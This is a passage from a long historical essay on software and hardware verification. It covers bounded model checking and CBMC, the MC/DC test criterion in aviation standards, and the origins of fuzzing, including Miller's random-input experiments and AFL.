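first step: (*a*₁ ↔ *c*₀ ∧ ¬*b*₀) ∧ (*b*₁ ↔ *d*₀ ∧ ¬*a*₀)

second step: (*a*₂ ↔ *c*₁ ∧ ¬*b*₁) ∧ (*b*₂ ↔ *d*₁ ∧ ¬*a*₁)

something went wrong: (*a*₁ ∧ *b*₁) ∨ (*a*₂ ∧ *b*₂)

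A solver finds that the formula is true if *c*₀ is false and *c*₁ and *d*₁ are both true, which is the counterexample from before. For *k* = 1 there is no solution, because *a*₀ is true and so *b*₁ must be false, but that result doesn't cover the second step. The controller has only four states, so it can reach every reachable state within three steps, and checking up to *k* = 3 would be a proof. On a real chip, the number of steps needed is usually far too large to check.

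Bounded model checking, as Biere and his colleagues called it, therefore mostly finds bugs and seldom proves their absence. But it was fast, and in some cases their tool instantly found an error in a design when the older method could not even build the BDDs for the starting states. If the user raises *k* one step at a time, the first counterexample found is the shortest, which makes it easier to understand.

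### C programs as formulas

Clarke then helped apply the method to software. In 2004, he, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda published CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. Chip designers sometimes use a C program as the reference for what a circuit should do, and Clarke and Kroening had already used bounded model checking to compare the two. *Property-based Code Slicing for Efficient Verification of OSEK/VDX Operating Systems* (2013) mentions that CBMC can check C against Verilog.

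A circuit repeats the same step at each tick, while a C program has loops, pointers and variables that it overwrites. CBMC copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times. It also gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns to it, so `x = x + 1` becomes *x*₁ = *x*₀ + 1. It then represents each 32-bit variable as 32 yes-or-no variables and the addition as the formula for an adding circuit. Programmers write assertions to state what should hold, and CBMC adds its own checks for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of an array.

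The Therac-25 illustrates the bound. Its software skipped a safety check when a counter rolled over to zero. If an engineer started the counter at zero and had CBMC copy the loop 200 times, CBMC would report no violation, because the fault appears on the 256th pass. If she let the counter start at any value, CBMC would find the fault in a single pass.

Checking a program takes a lot of computation when everything is reduced to single bits. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009) describes very large formulas for complicated arithmetic and for arrays, and the loss of information about the program's structure. It addressed these problems with SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to reason about numbers and arrays more directly. Program size was still a problem. When researchers ran CBMC on the whole of Trampoline, a small operating system kernel, it ran out of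 memory on a PC with 3 gigabytes while checking one assertion. For one mechanism in Linux, described in *Verification of the Tree-Based Hierarchical Read-Copy Update in the Linux Kernel* (2016), engineers first prepared the code by hand. They cut its links to the rest of the kernel, removed functions they considered irrelevant and changed how it stored data for each processor. This left 8,626 lines of C that CBMC could check automatically.

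In *The C Bounded Model Checker* (2023), Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig call CBMC, which they develop, one of the most successful software verification tools, but several Linux distributions also include it. In 2018 the CAV conference gave its award jointly to the inventors of bounded model checking for hardware and to Kroening and Lerda for extending it to software (JKU, *Bounded Model Checking*). Clarke worked on both the hardware method and its extension to software.

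Around 2000 Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research began SLAM, a project to check device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to printers, disks and other hardware. A faulty driver can crash the whole computer. Rajamani had helped to build a model checker called Mocha as a student at Berkeley. Since a driver has far too many states to explore, SLAM built a much simpler version of it whose variables were all yes-or-no facts, such as "the driver holds the lock". It explored that version with BDDs, much as model checkers explore a circuit. If it found a counterexample that could not happen in the real driver, SLAM added facts to rule it out and tried again.

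Microsoft turned SLAM into a product, Static Driver Verifier, and supplied it to outside companies that write drivers. It came with a list of rules for using Windows correctly, so those companies did not have to write a specification. Including the rules probably mattered as much as the algorithm.

### What the file formats carried

SAT solvers commonly read a plain text format called DIMACS. Each variable is a number, a minus sign means "not", and a zero ends each clause. The line `-1 -2 0` means that variable 1 is false or variable 2 is false. If each variable is true when one of the two traffic lights is green at a given tick, the line forbids both from being green at that tick.

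Nothing in such a file shows whether it came from a chip or a program. Sociologists call such an artefact a boundary object, because two communities can use it while understanding it differently. Someone who had never seen a circuit could write a faster solver, and hardware and software engineers would benefit without speaking to each other. Biere and his colleagues helped by publishing formulas from their 1999 tool as benchmarks in this format, and solver builders now compete on public collections. It is hard to say how much of the exchange came from the format and how much from people like Clarke, who would probably have moved the method between fields anyway.

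The tools built on top of the solvers had no such common format. The Hardware Model Checking Competition takes circuits, now mainly in the Btor2 language, and the International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) takes C programs. Each competition gives developers a reason to improve their tools on its own benchmarks, but no reason to make those tools read another competition's benchmarks. Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit-Based Program Verification*, write that hardware and software verification have largely evolved as separate research communities.

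Some algorithms moved from hardware to software verification after researchers rewrote them for programs, but one took almost twenty years. McMillan published a way of proving circuits safe in 2003, and it remained among the best available for hardware. *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (2022) reports that nobody had used the algorithm to verify programs. The paper's own implementation, in a software verifier, was competitive with the leading methods. The delay lasted until someone rebuilt the algorithm inside a different kind of tool. Secrecy can't explain it, because the algorithm was already well known in hardware.

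### Circuits translated into C

Instead of rewriting a tool to handle a new kind of problem, researchers can translate the problem into a form the tool already accepts. *Bridging Hardware and Software Analysis with Btor2C* (Beyer, Chien and Lee, 2023) presented a program that translates Btor2 circuits into C. The resulting C program is an endless loop in which each pass represents one clock cycle. The loop reads the inputs, computes the circuit's signals, checks the property and stores the next state. Any verifier for C can then try to check the circuit.

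In an extended version, Ates, Beyer and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,498 circuits. The table gives results for the 1,341 that contained no arrays. Of these, 865 were correct and 476 had a known fault.

| Tool | Built for | Circuits proved correct | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | hardware | 529 | 343 |
| AVR | hardware | 426 | 238 |
| BtorMC | hardware | 198 | 336 |
| CBMC | software | 208 | 369 |
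| CPAchecker | software | 184 | 86 |
| ESBMC | software | 93 | 323 |

The hardware tools were much better at proofs, but CBMC found the most faults. Counting the circuits with arrays, the software tools solved 40 tasks that no hardware tool solved, and 39 of those were faults. (The 2023 version gave 43 tasks.)

This makes software tools look more useful to chip designers than they probably are. ABC and AVR ran an algorithm that is particularly strong at proofs. When Ates and colleagues ran the hardware tools' own bounded model checking on the 476 faulty circuits, the software tools found only four faults that the hardware tools missed. CBMC also did better when it added several steps at a time instead of one, and hardware tool developers could copy that. Counting CBMC as an outsider is also a little odd, because its method came from hardware.

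A translator is one more program that engineers have to trust. *Btor2MLIR* (2023) describes another translator, which produces code in the intermediate language of a widely used compiler. Ates and colleagues combined it with a verifier called SeaHorn and got 344 false alarms and nine false proofs. They had not yet established whether the translator or the verifier caused these errors. Their own translator, Btor2C, produced no wrong answers with any of the tools they tried, but they were testing it against a competitor.

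Chien and colleagues went in the opposite direction with CPV, which turns C programs into circuits and gives them to hardware model checkers. Biere, one of the four authors, had helped invent bounded model checking 27 years earlier. They compared CPV with five leading software verifiers. Of 14,208 tasks that required checking whether a program can reach an error, CPV solved 9,483, slightly fewer than ESBMC's 9,631. It solved 606 that none of the other five could.

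But 283 of those 606 tasks were originally circuits. The Btor2C team had translated them into C and given them to the software competition's benchmark collection, and CPV turned them back into circuits, so a hardware tool ought to do well on them. The other 323 are better evidence that hardware methods help with software, though 277 came from a single category of benchmarks. CPV was weak on programs that create data structures in memory as they run. It solved only 72 of 237 such tasks, mainly because its translator could not handle many of them, while ESBMC solved 212.

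The two teams gave the software collection 1,224 tasks translated from hardware, and gave the hardware competition circuits translated from C programs. Developers in each field can now work on the other's problems without learning its languages.

### Models and code

Formal methods for software are also divided. One group models what a system should do, in languages such as Alloy, B, VDM and Z, and another proves properties of the code itself. For the traffic lights, a modeller might check whether every driver eventually gets across, while someone verifying the code might check whether it ever reads outside the bounds of an array.

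In June 2026 Meng, Namazov and colleagues, in *Making Software Meaningful*, described a "cultural gap" between modellers and verifiers, although the two groups often share members and tools. Modellers often did not connect their models to code, and verifiers mostly proved low-level properties or worked on infrastructure such as compilers and file systems. As verification became more popular, Meng and colleagues write, interest in modelling whole systems declined. Daniel Jackson, a co-author, created Alloy, so this account comes from a modeller whose field has lost ground. But he and his colleagues also give a practical reason for the gap: verifying code fully is so laborious that even partly connecting it to the behaviour users see takes "heroic efforts".

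One exception is Line 14 of the Paris Métro, where engineers proved the logic for the driverless trains in B before turning it into code. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* that proof replaced unit testing there, and that the developers have reported no faults since the line opened in 1998. Malhotra's group includes employees of a company that sells formal verification, and it naturally chose successes. It also cites NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Formal analysis before launch found five timing faults in the probe's control software, but another fault of the same kind later interrupted its operations in flight.

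In 2025 two Amazon engineers, Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai, described how teams at the company use a language called P to model a distributed service as a set of state machines that exchange messages. Amazon did this when it changed its S3 storage service so that readers always see the latest data. Engineers can later compare logs from the running service with the model to check whether the code followed the model during the recorded runs. This takes much less work than proving that the code matches the model, and it resembles Intel's use of simulation to check what its proofs assumed.

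### Proofs that look like tests

In *Towards making formal methods normal*, Reid, Church and colleagues (2020) estimated informally that significantly less than 1% of developers used formal verification. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they drew partly on earlier experience of persuading a hardware company to adopt it. They did not expect to persuade programmers by telling them that correctness is important. They wanted a tool to be useful enough within a week to justify the effort, and admitted that much formal verification of software might not meet that standard within a year.

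Reid and colleagues started from tests that programmers already write. In the language Rust, a programmer can state that for any *a* and *b* from 1 to 1,000, the product *a* × *b* lies between 1 and 1,000,000. An ordinary testing library checks this on random pairs. They wrote a replacement that passes the same test to a verifier, which tries to prove it for all million pairs. The programmer can run the quick random version during the day and the slower proof when it seems worthwhile.

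Reid and colleagues accepted that a programmer who never writes a full specification gets no proof that the whole program is correct, and loses the clearer thinking that writing one is supposed to encourage. They had only an early prototype and no trial with users, so their paper is better evidence of the obstacles than of the remedy. KLEE, one of the verifiers they used, had more than 140 command-line options. Managers also needed a way to measure progress, and Intel's graphics engineers had needed one too.

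Amazon had a similar practice for C. Its engineers wrote short programs that set up a piece of code for checking and passed it to CBMC. These programs could not also be used as random tests, but Reid and colleagues thought that would be easy to change. Amazon also formed a specialist team to act as an intermediary between the verification tools and the other developers, and reported good results. That would be harder for an open-source project to copy, since it has no central staff to assign.

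Medical device makers have been slower to change. Malhotra and colleagues report that companies building artificial organs still rely mainly on testing, four decades after the Therac-25 accidents. The usual standard for medical software, IEC 62304, grades software by the harm its failure could cause and requires more checking for higher grades. Malhotra and colleagues write that engineers normally meet these requirements by testing the software and measuring coverage.

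## A test criterion written into aviation rules

Aviation authorities are more specific about coverage than the medical standard is. For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, they expect tests to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each yes-or-no condition in the program's logic can change the outcome by itself. The criterion appears in DO-178B, guidance published in December 1992 by RTCA, an American standards organisation. DO-178B is not a law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised it a month later, and following it became the main way to get aircraft software approved. Its 2011 successor, DO-178C, still requires MC/DC for the most critical software, as Rapita Systems' *What is MC/DC?* explains.

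### From "A or B" to *n* + 1 tests

In DO-178B, a condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it, and a decision is the whole expression the conditions form. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) uses the decision "A or B" to compare the usual criteria. In the table, TF means A is true and B is false.

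| Criterion | What the tests must do | Example tests | A mistake they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | Make the decision true and false | TF, FF | Leaving out B |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition true and false | TF, FT | A decision that is always true |
| Condition/decision coverage | Both of the above | TT, FF | "And" instead of "or" |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | TF, FT, FF | "A or B, but not both" |
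| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination | TT, TF, FT, FF | None in this decision |

Statement coverage is weaker than all of these, since each line needs only one test that reaches it. Glenford Myers called it "so weak that it is generally considered useless" in his 1979 book on testing.

In the three MC/DC tests, changing only A (from TF to FF) changes the decision, and so does changing only B (from FT to FF). If a programmer had left out B or written "and" instead of "or", the code would give a wrong answer on at least one of the tests.

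Suppose "and" joins *n* conditions. One test makes them all true, and *n* more tests each make a different one false, so *n* + 1 tests show the effect of every condition. (For "or", true and false are swapped.) Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ tests. With 36 conditions, the first method needs 37 tests and the second needs about 69 billion. At 100 tests a second, the first takes less than half a second and the second takes almost 22 years.

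Aircraft software does contain expressions this long. In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, Chilenski (2001) extracted 20,256 logical expressions from five electronic units on two aircraft models. About four-fifths had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage, but the two longest had 49 and 76 conditions.

The corrected formula for the mixer's motor in the first section has four conditions:

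`run := closed and not stop and (start or run)`

Five of the sixteen possible tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | `closed` | `stop` | `start` | `run` before | `run` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | true | true | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | false | false | false |
| 5 | true | false | false | true | true |

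Comparing test 1 with tests 2, 3 and 4 shows the effects of the door, the stop button and the start button, respectively. Comparing test 4 with test 5 shows the effect of a motor that is already running.

A lethal program can pass all five. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes

`run := (closed and not stop and start) or run`

Once this motor is on, neither pressing stop nor opening the door will turn it off. Every test in the table still gives the right answer, because none of them involves pressing stop or opening the door while the motor is running. The five tests also achieve full MC/DC on the wrong formula. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, found the same weakness in shorter expressions. They write that tests that satisfy MC/DC usually expose a wrong operator or variable but show no clear pattern of catching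 misplaced brackets.

A tester could have replaced test 2 with one that opens the door while the motor runs. Paired with test 5, the replacement shows the door's effect as well as test 2 does, and it exposes the error immediately. Either choice satisfies MC/DC, so the tester needs a hazard analysis to know that the replacement matters much more for protecting the operator's hand.

### Where the three communities meet

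DO-178B connects testing to safety at the level of the whole program. A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems determines how severe the consequences of a software failure could be, and that severity sets the software's level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and only level A requires MC/DC. Level B requires decision coverage, level C requires statement coverage, and level D requires only tests that cover the program's high-level requirements. Under such a rule, AECL would have had to use its safety analysis of the Therac-25 to determine how thoroughly to test the software, instead of assuming that the testing was adequate.

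DO-178B takes the idea of coverage from software testing but restricts its use. Testers must write their tests from the requirements, and only then measure which parts of the code those tests missed. A gap may mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the program contains code nobody asked for. If testers wrote tests from the code itself, they would tend to accept whatever the code did as correct. An earlier edition, DO-178A, had asked for tests based on the code without defining what kind.

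The mixer's original program, which had no rule for a door that opens during a run, shows why the restriction matters. The three tests in the first section, plus one with the door closed and nobody pressing anything, achieve MC/DC, and the program passes all four. Only the requirement that an open door must stop the motor would lead a tester to open the door during a run.

The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues, which NASA published for software developers and the officials who check their work, uses methods from chip engineering. It shows readers how to draw each decision as a circuit of logic gates and apply two ideas from circuit testing. Controllability is the ability to give a gate the inputs a test needs, and observability is the ability to see the gate's output from outside.

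In the mixer's formula, an "or" gate combines `start` and `run`, and its output goes to an "and" gate. If the door is open, the "and" gate produces false whatever the "or" gate does, so a test with the door open cannot check the "or" gate. The tutorial calls such a test masked, and the analyst crosses it off for that gate. In the table above, this rules out tests 2 and 3. Tests 1, 4 and 5 provide exactly the combinations the "or" gate needs: TF, FF and FT.

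Drawing gates also helps with a flaw in DO-178B's definition. To show the effect of one condition, a tester had to hold all the others fixed. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", each A counts as a separate condition under the definition, but a tester can't change one without changing the other. Chilenski found closely linked conditions like these in only 72 of his 20,256 expressions. He recommended a looser form, masking MC/DC, in which other conditions may change as long as they can't affect the outcome.

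He based it on the Boolean difference, a formula from a textbook on switching theory, the mathematics of logic circuits. For a decision *F*, the Boolean difference with respect to A is

*F*(A true) xor *F*(A false)

where "xor" is true if its two sides differ. For "A or (B and C)" this gives

true xor (B and C) = not (B and C)

so A decides the outcome except when B and C are both true. That leaves three combinations of B and C. If they have to stay fixed, three pairs of tests can show the effect of A. If they may change from one allowed combination to another, nine pairs can. Masking can also bring the total below *n* + 1. For "(A or B) and (C or D)", the four tests FFTF, TFFF, TFTF and FTFT are enough. A group of certification officials agreed in February 2001 that masking should be acceptable, and DO-178C's definition allows it.

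These links suggest, but do not prove, that MC/DC itself came from hardware. A pair of tests that shows the effect of A would also reveal a wire stuck at true or false, a standard fault to check for in a newly made chip. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994), the original paper on the criterion, cites books on logic design and switching theory. It also cites Kenneth Foster, whose *Error Sensitive Test Cases Analysis (ESTCA)* (1980) explicitly adapted a technique for analysing hardware failures into three rules for choosing software tests.

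But Chilenski and Miller mostly cite work on software, and they describe the criterion as a response to the need to test complex logical expressions in safety-critical programs. Chilenski worked at Boeing and Miller at Rockwell's Collins avionics division, where they could have encountered that problem independently of chip testers. The masking form and the tutorial's teaching method clearly came from hardware, but it is only plausible that the criterion itself did.

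### Trying it on a satellite

Critics in the aviation industry complained that MC/DC was expensive and found few errors that mattered, but companies had good reason not to publish their test results. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, tested it on software whose results they could publish. HETE-2 was a small satellite that MIT was building for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. Its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept it pointing in the right direction, and a software failure could have meant losing the satellite.

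The testers first ran tests based on the specification in a simulator. They then used coverage tools to find code those tests had not covered to the MC/DC standard, and wrote more tests to fill the gaps. Dupuy and Leveson compared the results of the two stages.

The tests from the specification found a threshold that was a thousand times too high and a time delay that the program sometimes ignored, among other errors. Most of the code they missed dealt with faults, such as a broken sensor, that had never occurred in the simulations. Filling the gaps exposed several more problems:

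- The program originally recorded the state of the solar panels as 1 for unfolded and 0 for folded. A later version used four bits, one for each panel, but parts of the code still checked for 1. With all the panels out, the program therefore used the wrong figures for how the satellite's mass was distributed. The effect was too small for anyone to notice in the simulations.
- When one of the two magnetometers gave a bad reading, the code that should have handled the error crashed.
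- If one sun sensor failed, the program ignored all of them. This made sense for a brief interruption but not for a permanent failure.

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. That figure includes all the work based on the code's structure, much of which a criterion weaker than MC/DC would also have required. Only 11% of the program's decisions combined several conditions, so MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage. In Chilenski's aircraft software, about 19% of expressions had several conditions, so the difference in effort could well be larger there.

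Dupuy and Leveson conclude that a criterion weaker than MC/DC would not have given the same level of safety, but their evidence for this is thin. They describe one problem that only MC/DC revealed, and it would have done no damage. Decision coverage would have been enough to find the error with the solar panels. They attribute this to luck, because the decision happened to contain an "or", and decision coverage could have missed the same mistake in a decision with an "and". The argument is sound, but it rests on a hypothetical error, and they admit that one program can't settle the question. The study is much better evidence for measuring some kind of structural coverage than for choosing MC/DC.

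They also remark that regulators impose MC/DC to make software safe, although the testing has no direct connection to the safety requirements. This mattered little on HETE-2, where every extra test concerned an important feature of the software. Code that handles faults is important for safety and easy to forget in testing, so a search for untested code will often lead to something that matters, but it would not lead to the misplaced brackets in the mixer's formula.

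### The price, and a way to avoid paying it

Leveson had also helped with an industry survey reported in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999). Of the 300 people who responded, more than 75% said MC/DC was difficult to achieve, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many worked for companies that had to pay this cost, so they had a reason to complain, but they also knew how large it was.

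Chilenski mainly replied that critics had mistaken the purpose of structural coverage. In his view, it checks whether the tests based on requirements were good enough, and finding errors is secondary. He usually found that low coverage meant programmers had made design decisions without writing them down, and he thought a company should respond by correcting its development process. He also calculated that MC/DC is much more likely than decision coverage to detect an error in a logical expression and requires relatively few tests. But he measured cost by the number of tests and did not examine whether the errors found justify the money. He had co-invented the criterion and worked for a company that had to comply with it, so he had reasons to be both generous and sceptical.

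Programmers can make MC/DC cheaper by rewriting the code. The mixer's formula could become two lines:

`request := start or run`

`run := closed and not stop and request`

The motor behaves as before. But the first line is now a separate decision, and a test with the door open counts towards covering it, even though the result can't affect the motor. The tester no longer has to ensure that an error in "start or run" would show.

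In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2016), Gay, Rajan and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They produced two versions of each of four real avionics systems, one with long expressions and one with the same logic split into short ones. They generated tests for both versions and planted faults to see which tests would catch them. The long versions needed 125% to 1,567% more tests. Tests generated for the short versions found 18% to 99% fewer faults when run on the long versions than tests generated for the long versions did.

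Gay and colleagues call this "cheating", although they accept that programmers may split an expression just to make it readable. The danger is probably smaller in practice than in their experiment, because they generated tests from the code, while DO-178B requires tests based on requirements. Still, a developer under pressure has a financial reason to choose the version that needs fewer tests. HETE-2's programmers had also kept their decisions simple, by using chains of "if" and "else". Dupuy and Leveson noted that this made MC/DC easier to achieve but made the code harder to read and more prone to mistakes.

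### Chips and proofs under separate documents

If an aircraft maker put a formula like the mixer's in level A software, its tests would have to achieve MC/DC. The same formula on a custom chip would fall under a different document, DO-254, *Design Assurance Guidance for Airborne Electronic Hardware*, which RTCA published in April 2000. DO-178B covered only software, and by then designers could put a lot of complicated logic in custom and programmable chips.

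Extending DO-178B to chips would have left gaps, because hardware developers, unlike programmers, also have to control manufacturing and the supply of parts. They also had their own tools and habits, which probably made a separate document easier to agree on. DO-254 uses the same five levels, again based on a safety assessment, but has its own verification methods. At the top two levels it calls for additional evidence, and developers can choose among several kinds, including formal methods. It does not prescribe MC/DC.

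DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that a developer could propose. RTCA published a separate document on them, DO-333, alongside DO-178C in December 2011. DO-333 lets a developer replace some tests with proofs, mainly tests that check small parts of a program against detailed requirements. The developer has to justify the method and every assumption behind it. Proving code doesn't involve running it, so instead of measuring which lines have run, the developer must show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains nothing unintended. Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory, which is a practical answer to Fetzer's objection that a proof can't guarantee what a physical machine will do.

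Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs for some of the A380's software before DO-333 existed, and its work remains the best-known example. Few other companies have published comparable work, so proof has probably displaced only a small part of aviation's testing. One reason may be the effort needed to start. Intel's engineers saved effort only when proof replaced the testing of a whole component, and they could reuse proofs from earlier processors. DO-333 lets an aircraft maker make the same replacement, but someone still has to write the first set of formal specifications.

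### What the standard spread and what it fixed in place

MC/DC is also used well beyond aircraft. The encyclopaedia article *Modified condition/decision coverage* cites IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics; ISO 26262, the standard for cars; and NASA's rules for its own software. The industrial and car standards recommend MC/DC most strongly for their most critical software. Within aviation, the tutorial had a lasting influence. *Appendix C of DOT/FAA/AR-01/18* (cMh, 2020), a message to a system safety mailing list, reports that some of the project's material went into the official supporting document for DO-178C.

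Tools for measuring MC/DC took longer to develop. A 2007 FAA study proposed a set of tests for these tools, to make their approval more accurate and consistent. Many engineers also relied on a shortcut, wrongly assuming that tests achieve MC/DC if they take every branch in the compiled program both ways. The expression "(A and B) or C" is a counterexample. A compiled program usually checks A first, then B if A is true, and C only if the result is still undecided. Three tests can take all of these branches both ways (A and B true; A true, B false and C true; A and C false), but MC/DC needs at least four tests for three conditions. In 2024 two widely used free compilers, GCC and Clang, added options to measure MC/DC, so programmers without an aviation budget can now check whether their tests achieve it.

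The criterion probably would not have spread so far without DO-178B. Most people surveyed in 1999 thought it was difficult and expensive, and companies seldom adopt such criteria voluntarily. The standard also gave toolmakers a fixed requirement to build for, and gave NASA and the FAA a reason to pay for tutorials and research that any industry could use.

The same standard made the criterion hard to replace. In 2002 Sergiy Vilkomir proposed a stronger version, reinforced condition/decision coverage, but DO-178C kept MC/DC nine years later. This may have been the right decision, since later research found that some forms of MC/DC gave better coverage than the proposed replacement. The rules did change in other respects. Officials accepted masking, and proof became a recognised alternative to some tests. But MC/DC is still the measure of good testing at level A, and the loophole that Gay and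 colleagues measured remains. In 2016 they recommended that companies calculate coverage on the version of the code with long expressions, but a developer who splits those expressions up can still report 100%.

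## Random testing invented several times

A tester who aims for full MC/DC has a reason for every test she writes. In random testing, a program makes up the inputs and the tester waits for something to break. Programmers did this long before they had a name for it. Weinberg (2017), in *fuzz testing and fuzz history*, recalled that in the 1950s he and every other programmer he knew tested programs with punched cards taken from the trash. (This is the same Gerald Weinberg who formed the Project Mercury test team.)

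Two communities later turned random testing into an industrial method by measuring coverage, so that the results of old tests could guide new ones. Chip engineers were doing this in the 1990s. Security researchers started from a student project on crashing Unix programs, had much the same method by 2013, and called it fuzzing. In 2018 chip researchers borrowed the security version, although their own field had published on the idea for almost twenty years.

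### Random but legal

Purely random bits make poor test input for a chip because most designs expect input in a fixed form. A processor given random bits would spend much of its time rejecting illegal instructions. Chip engineers therefore write constraints, such as "the address must exist and be a multiple of four", and a solver picks random values that satisfy them. They call this constrained random verification.

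Yoav Hollander, a chip verification engineer, described the full practice in Foretellix's *FV has much better PR than CDV* (2015). The tests run unattended day and night. They are weighted towards rare situations over ordinary use, and each failure comes with the random seed that reproduces it. Like Intel's testers, engineers list the situations they want to reach, such as an interrupt that arrives when a buffer is full, and call the share reached so far functional coverage. They then adjust the constraints to reach the situations still missing. Engineers call this process coverage-driven verification (CDV). Hollander admits that collecting and analysing coverage is the part engineers most often skip.

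An obvious improvement is to have a program adjust the constraints, which researchers call coverage-directed generation. *RFUZZ* (Laeufer and colleagues, 2018) cites several early attempts. Shmuel Ur and Yaov Yadin presented a version at the Design Automation Conference in 1999. In 2001, one group tuned random processor instructions with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful candidates and varies them, and another evaluated the cost of coverage-directed generation on an IBM mainframe. Shai Fine and Avi Ziv tried Bayesian networks in 2003. Yet *RFUZZ* reports that by 2018 the method had still not found "the widespread adoption that one would expect".

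### A thunderstorm in Wisconsin

During a storm one night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line. The storm caused noise on the line, which produced garbage characters that crashed the programs receiving them. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter from a textbook he co-wrote, describes how he turned this into a class project. Three teams attempted it and one succeeded. The two students on that team crashed between 25% and 33% of the utility programs they tried on each version of Unix, then traced every crash to its cause.

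Academic software engineers did not welcome the results. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, recall reviews that were "outright hostile and insulting". One reviewer suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science. The textbook chapter attributes the reaction to the paper's lack of formal prose and equations. *Communications of the ACM*, a general computing journal, finally published the paper in December 1990.

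This account comes from Miller, whose paper was rejected, decades after the fact, and nobody has published the reviews. But it is consistent with where his group published. Its 1995 study was a departmental technical report, and its 2000 study appeared at a symposium on Windows. The 2020 study appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, one of the main journals of the field that had rejected the first study. Miller taught operating systems, so he may have preferred some of the earlier outlets anyway.

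The reviewers may also have had a reasonable objection, because Miller's students counted a program as correct if it didn't crash or hang. The textbook chapter concedes that a compiler could pass this test by answering every program with the Gettysburg Address in Latin. A tester might also object that customers don't type random characters.

Attackers, however, send programs input that no customer would. While the students were running their tests, Robert Morris's worm was disrupting the early internet by exploiting a program that wrote past the end of a buffer. Errors of that kind were also the largest category in the students' results, and the 1990 paper suggested using random input to look for security holes. Security researchers took up the idea, but Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) estimates that large software companies needed another 15 to 20 years to make fuzzing standard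 practice.

Adoption remained uneven. When Miller and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2020, random input crashed or hung 12% of the utilities they tested on Linux, 16% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD. Some of the bugs had been in the code for years, and regular use of the 1988 method would have found them.

Testing researchers still describe fuzzers as another field's invention. *Mind the Gap* (Brandt, Castelluccio and colleagues, 2024), a software engineering conference paper, calls them tools "from the security community". It contrasts fuzzers, which companies use successfully, with the testing field's own test generators, which reach high coverage but produce tests that developers find hard to understand. At Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fuzzers find about a quarter of serious security vulnerabilities.

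### Keeping the inputs that get further

Blind random input seldom gets past a program's first checks. Suppose a program asks for a four-digit code and checks the digits one at a time. Random guessing takes 10,000 attempts on average. But if the tester can see which parts of the program ran, she will notice that a guess with the right first digit reached code that no earlier guess had reached. She can keep that digit and vary the rest. Each digit costs nine wrong guesses on average, so she needs about

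4 × 9 + 1 = 37

attempts. For a code of 15 digits, blind guessing takes 10¹⁵ attempts and guessing with feedback takes 136.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski released in 2013, automated this. The user supplies a few sample files, and AFL puts them in a queue. As the project's page, Google's *american fuzzy lop*, explains, it then repeats the same steps:

1. Take the next file from the queue and trim it, as long as the program still behaves the same way.
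2. Make many altered copies, for example by flipping bits.
3. Run the program on each copy.
4. If a copy makes the program move between two pieces of code in a way that AFL hasn't seen before, add that copy to the queue.

AFL detects these moves by replacing the ordinary compiler with one that adds a few instructions at each branch. These instructions update a small table of counters as the program runs, which takes little time. Zalewski cared a great deal about speed, and in AFL++'s *Historical Notes* he points out that a clever tool that is ten times more likely to find a bug on each run but a hundred times slower is worse overall. He also gave AFL just three settings, because he thought users of other fuzzers had to guess at too many.

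Zalewski traces AFL mainly to experiments in 2007 by Tavis Ormandy, who used coverage to pick the best starting files from a large collection. Zalewski wrote a more ambitious fuzzer that year but abandoned it because it was fragile and hardly better than brute force. He also credits Jared DeMott, who had presented similar work at the Defcon hacker conference a few weeks earlier. AFL's page describes the tool as a genetic algorithm guided by coverage. Chip researchers had published an algorithm of that kind in 2001, but Zalewski doesn't name any chip engineers.

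This looks like parallel invention. Zalewski discusses his influences in detail and had no obvious reason to hide one, though he also warns that "attribution is hard". By 2015 at least one person, Hollander, had noticed the resemblance and written on the Foretellix blog that fuzzing was roughly "the name security people gave to CDV".

### What each method was missing

| Step | Coverage-driven verification of chips | Fuzzing with AFL |
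|---|---|---|
| Generate an input | A solver picks random values within constraints that an engineer wrote | AFL alters a file it has kept |
| Run it | In a slow simulation of the chip | On the program itself, at nearly full speed |
| Recognise a failure | Compare the result with a reference model, and check assertions | Watch for a crash or a hang |
| Measure coverage | Count the situations reached from the engineers' list, and often lines of code | Count moves between pieces of code |
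| Use the coverage | An engineer reads a report and changes the constraints | AFL keeps any input that did something new |

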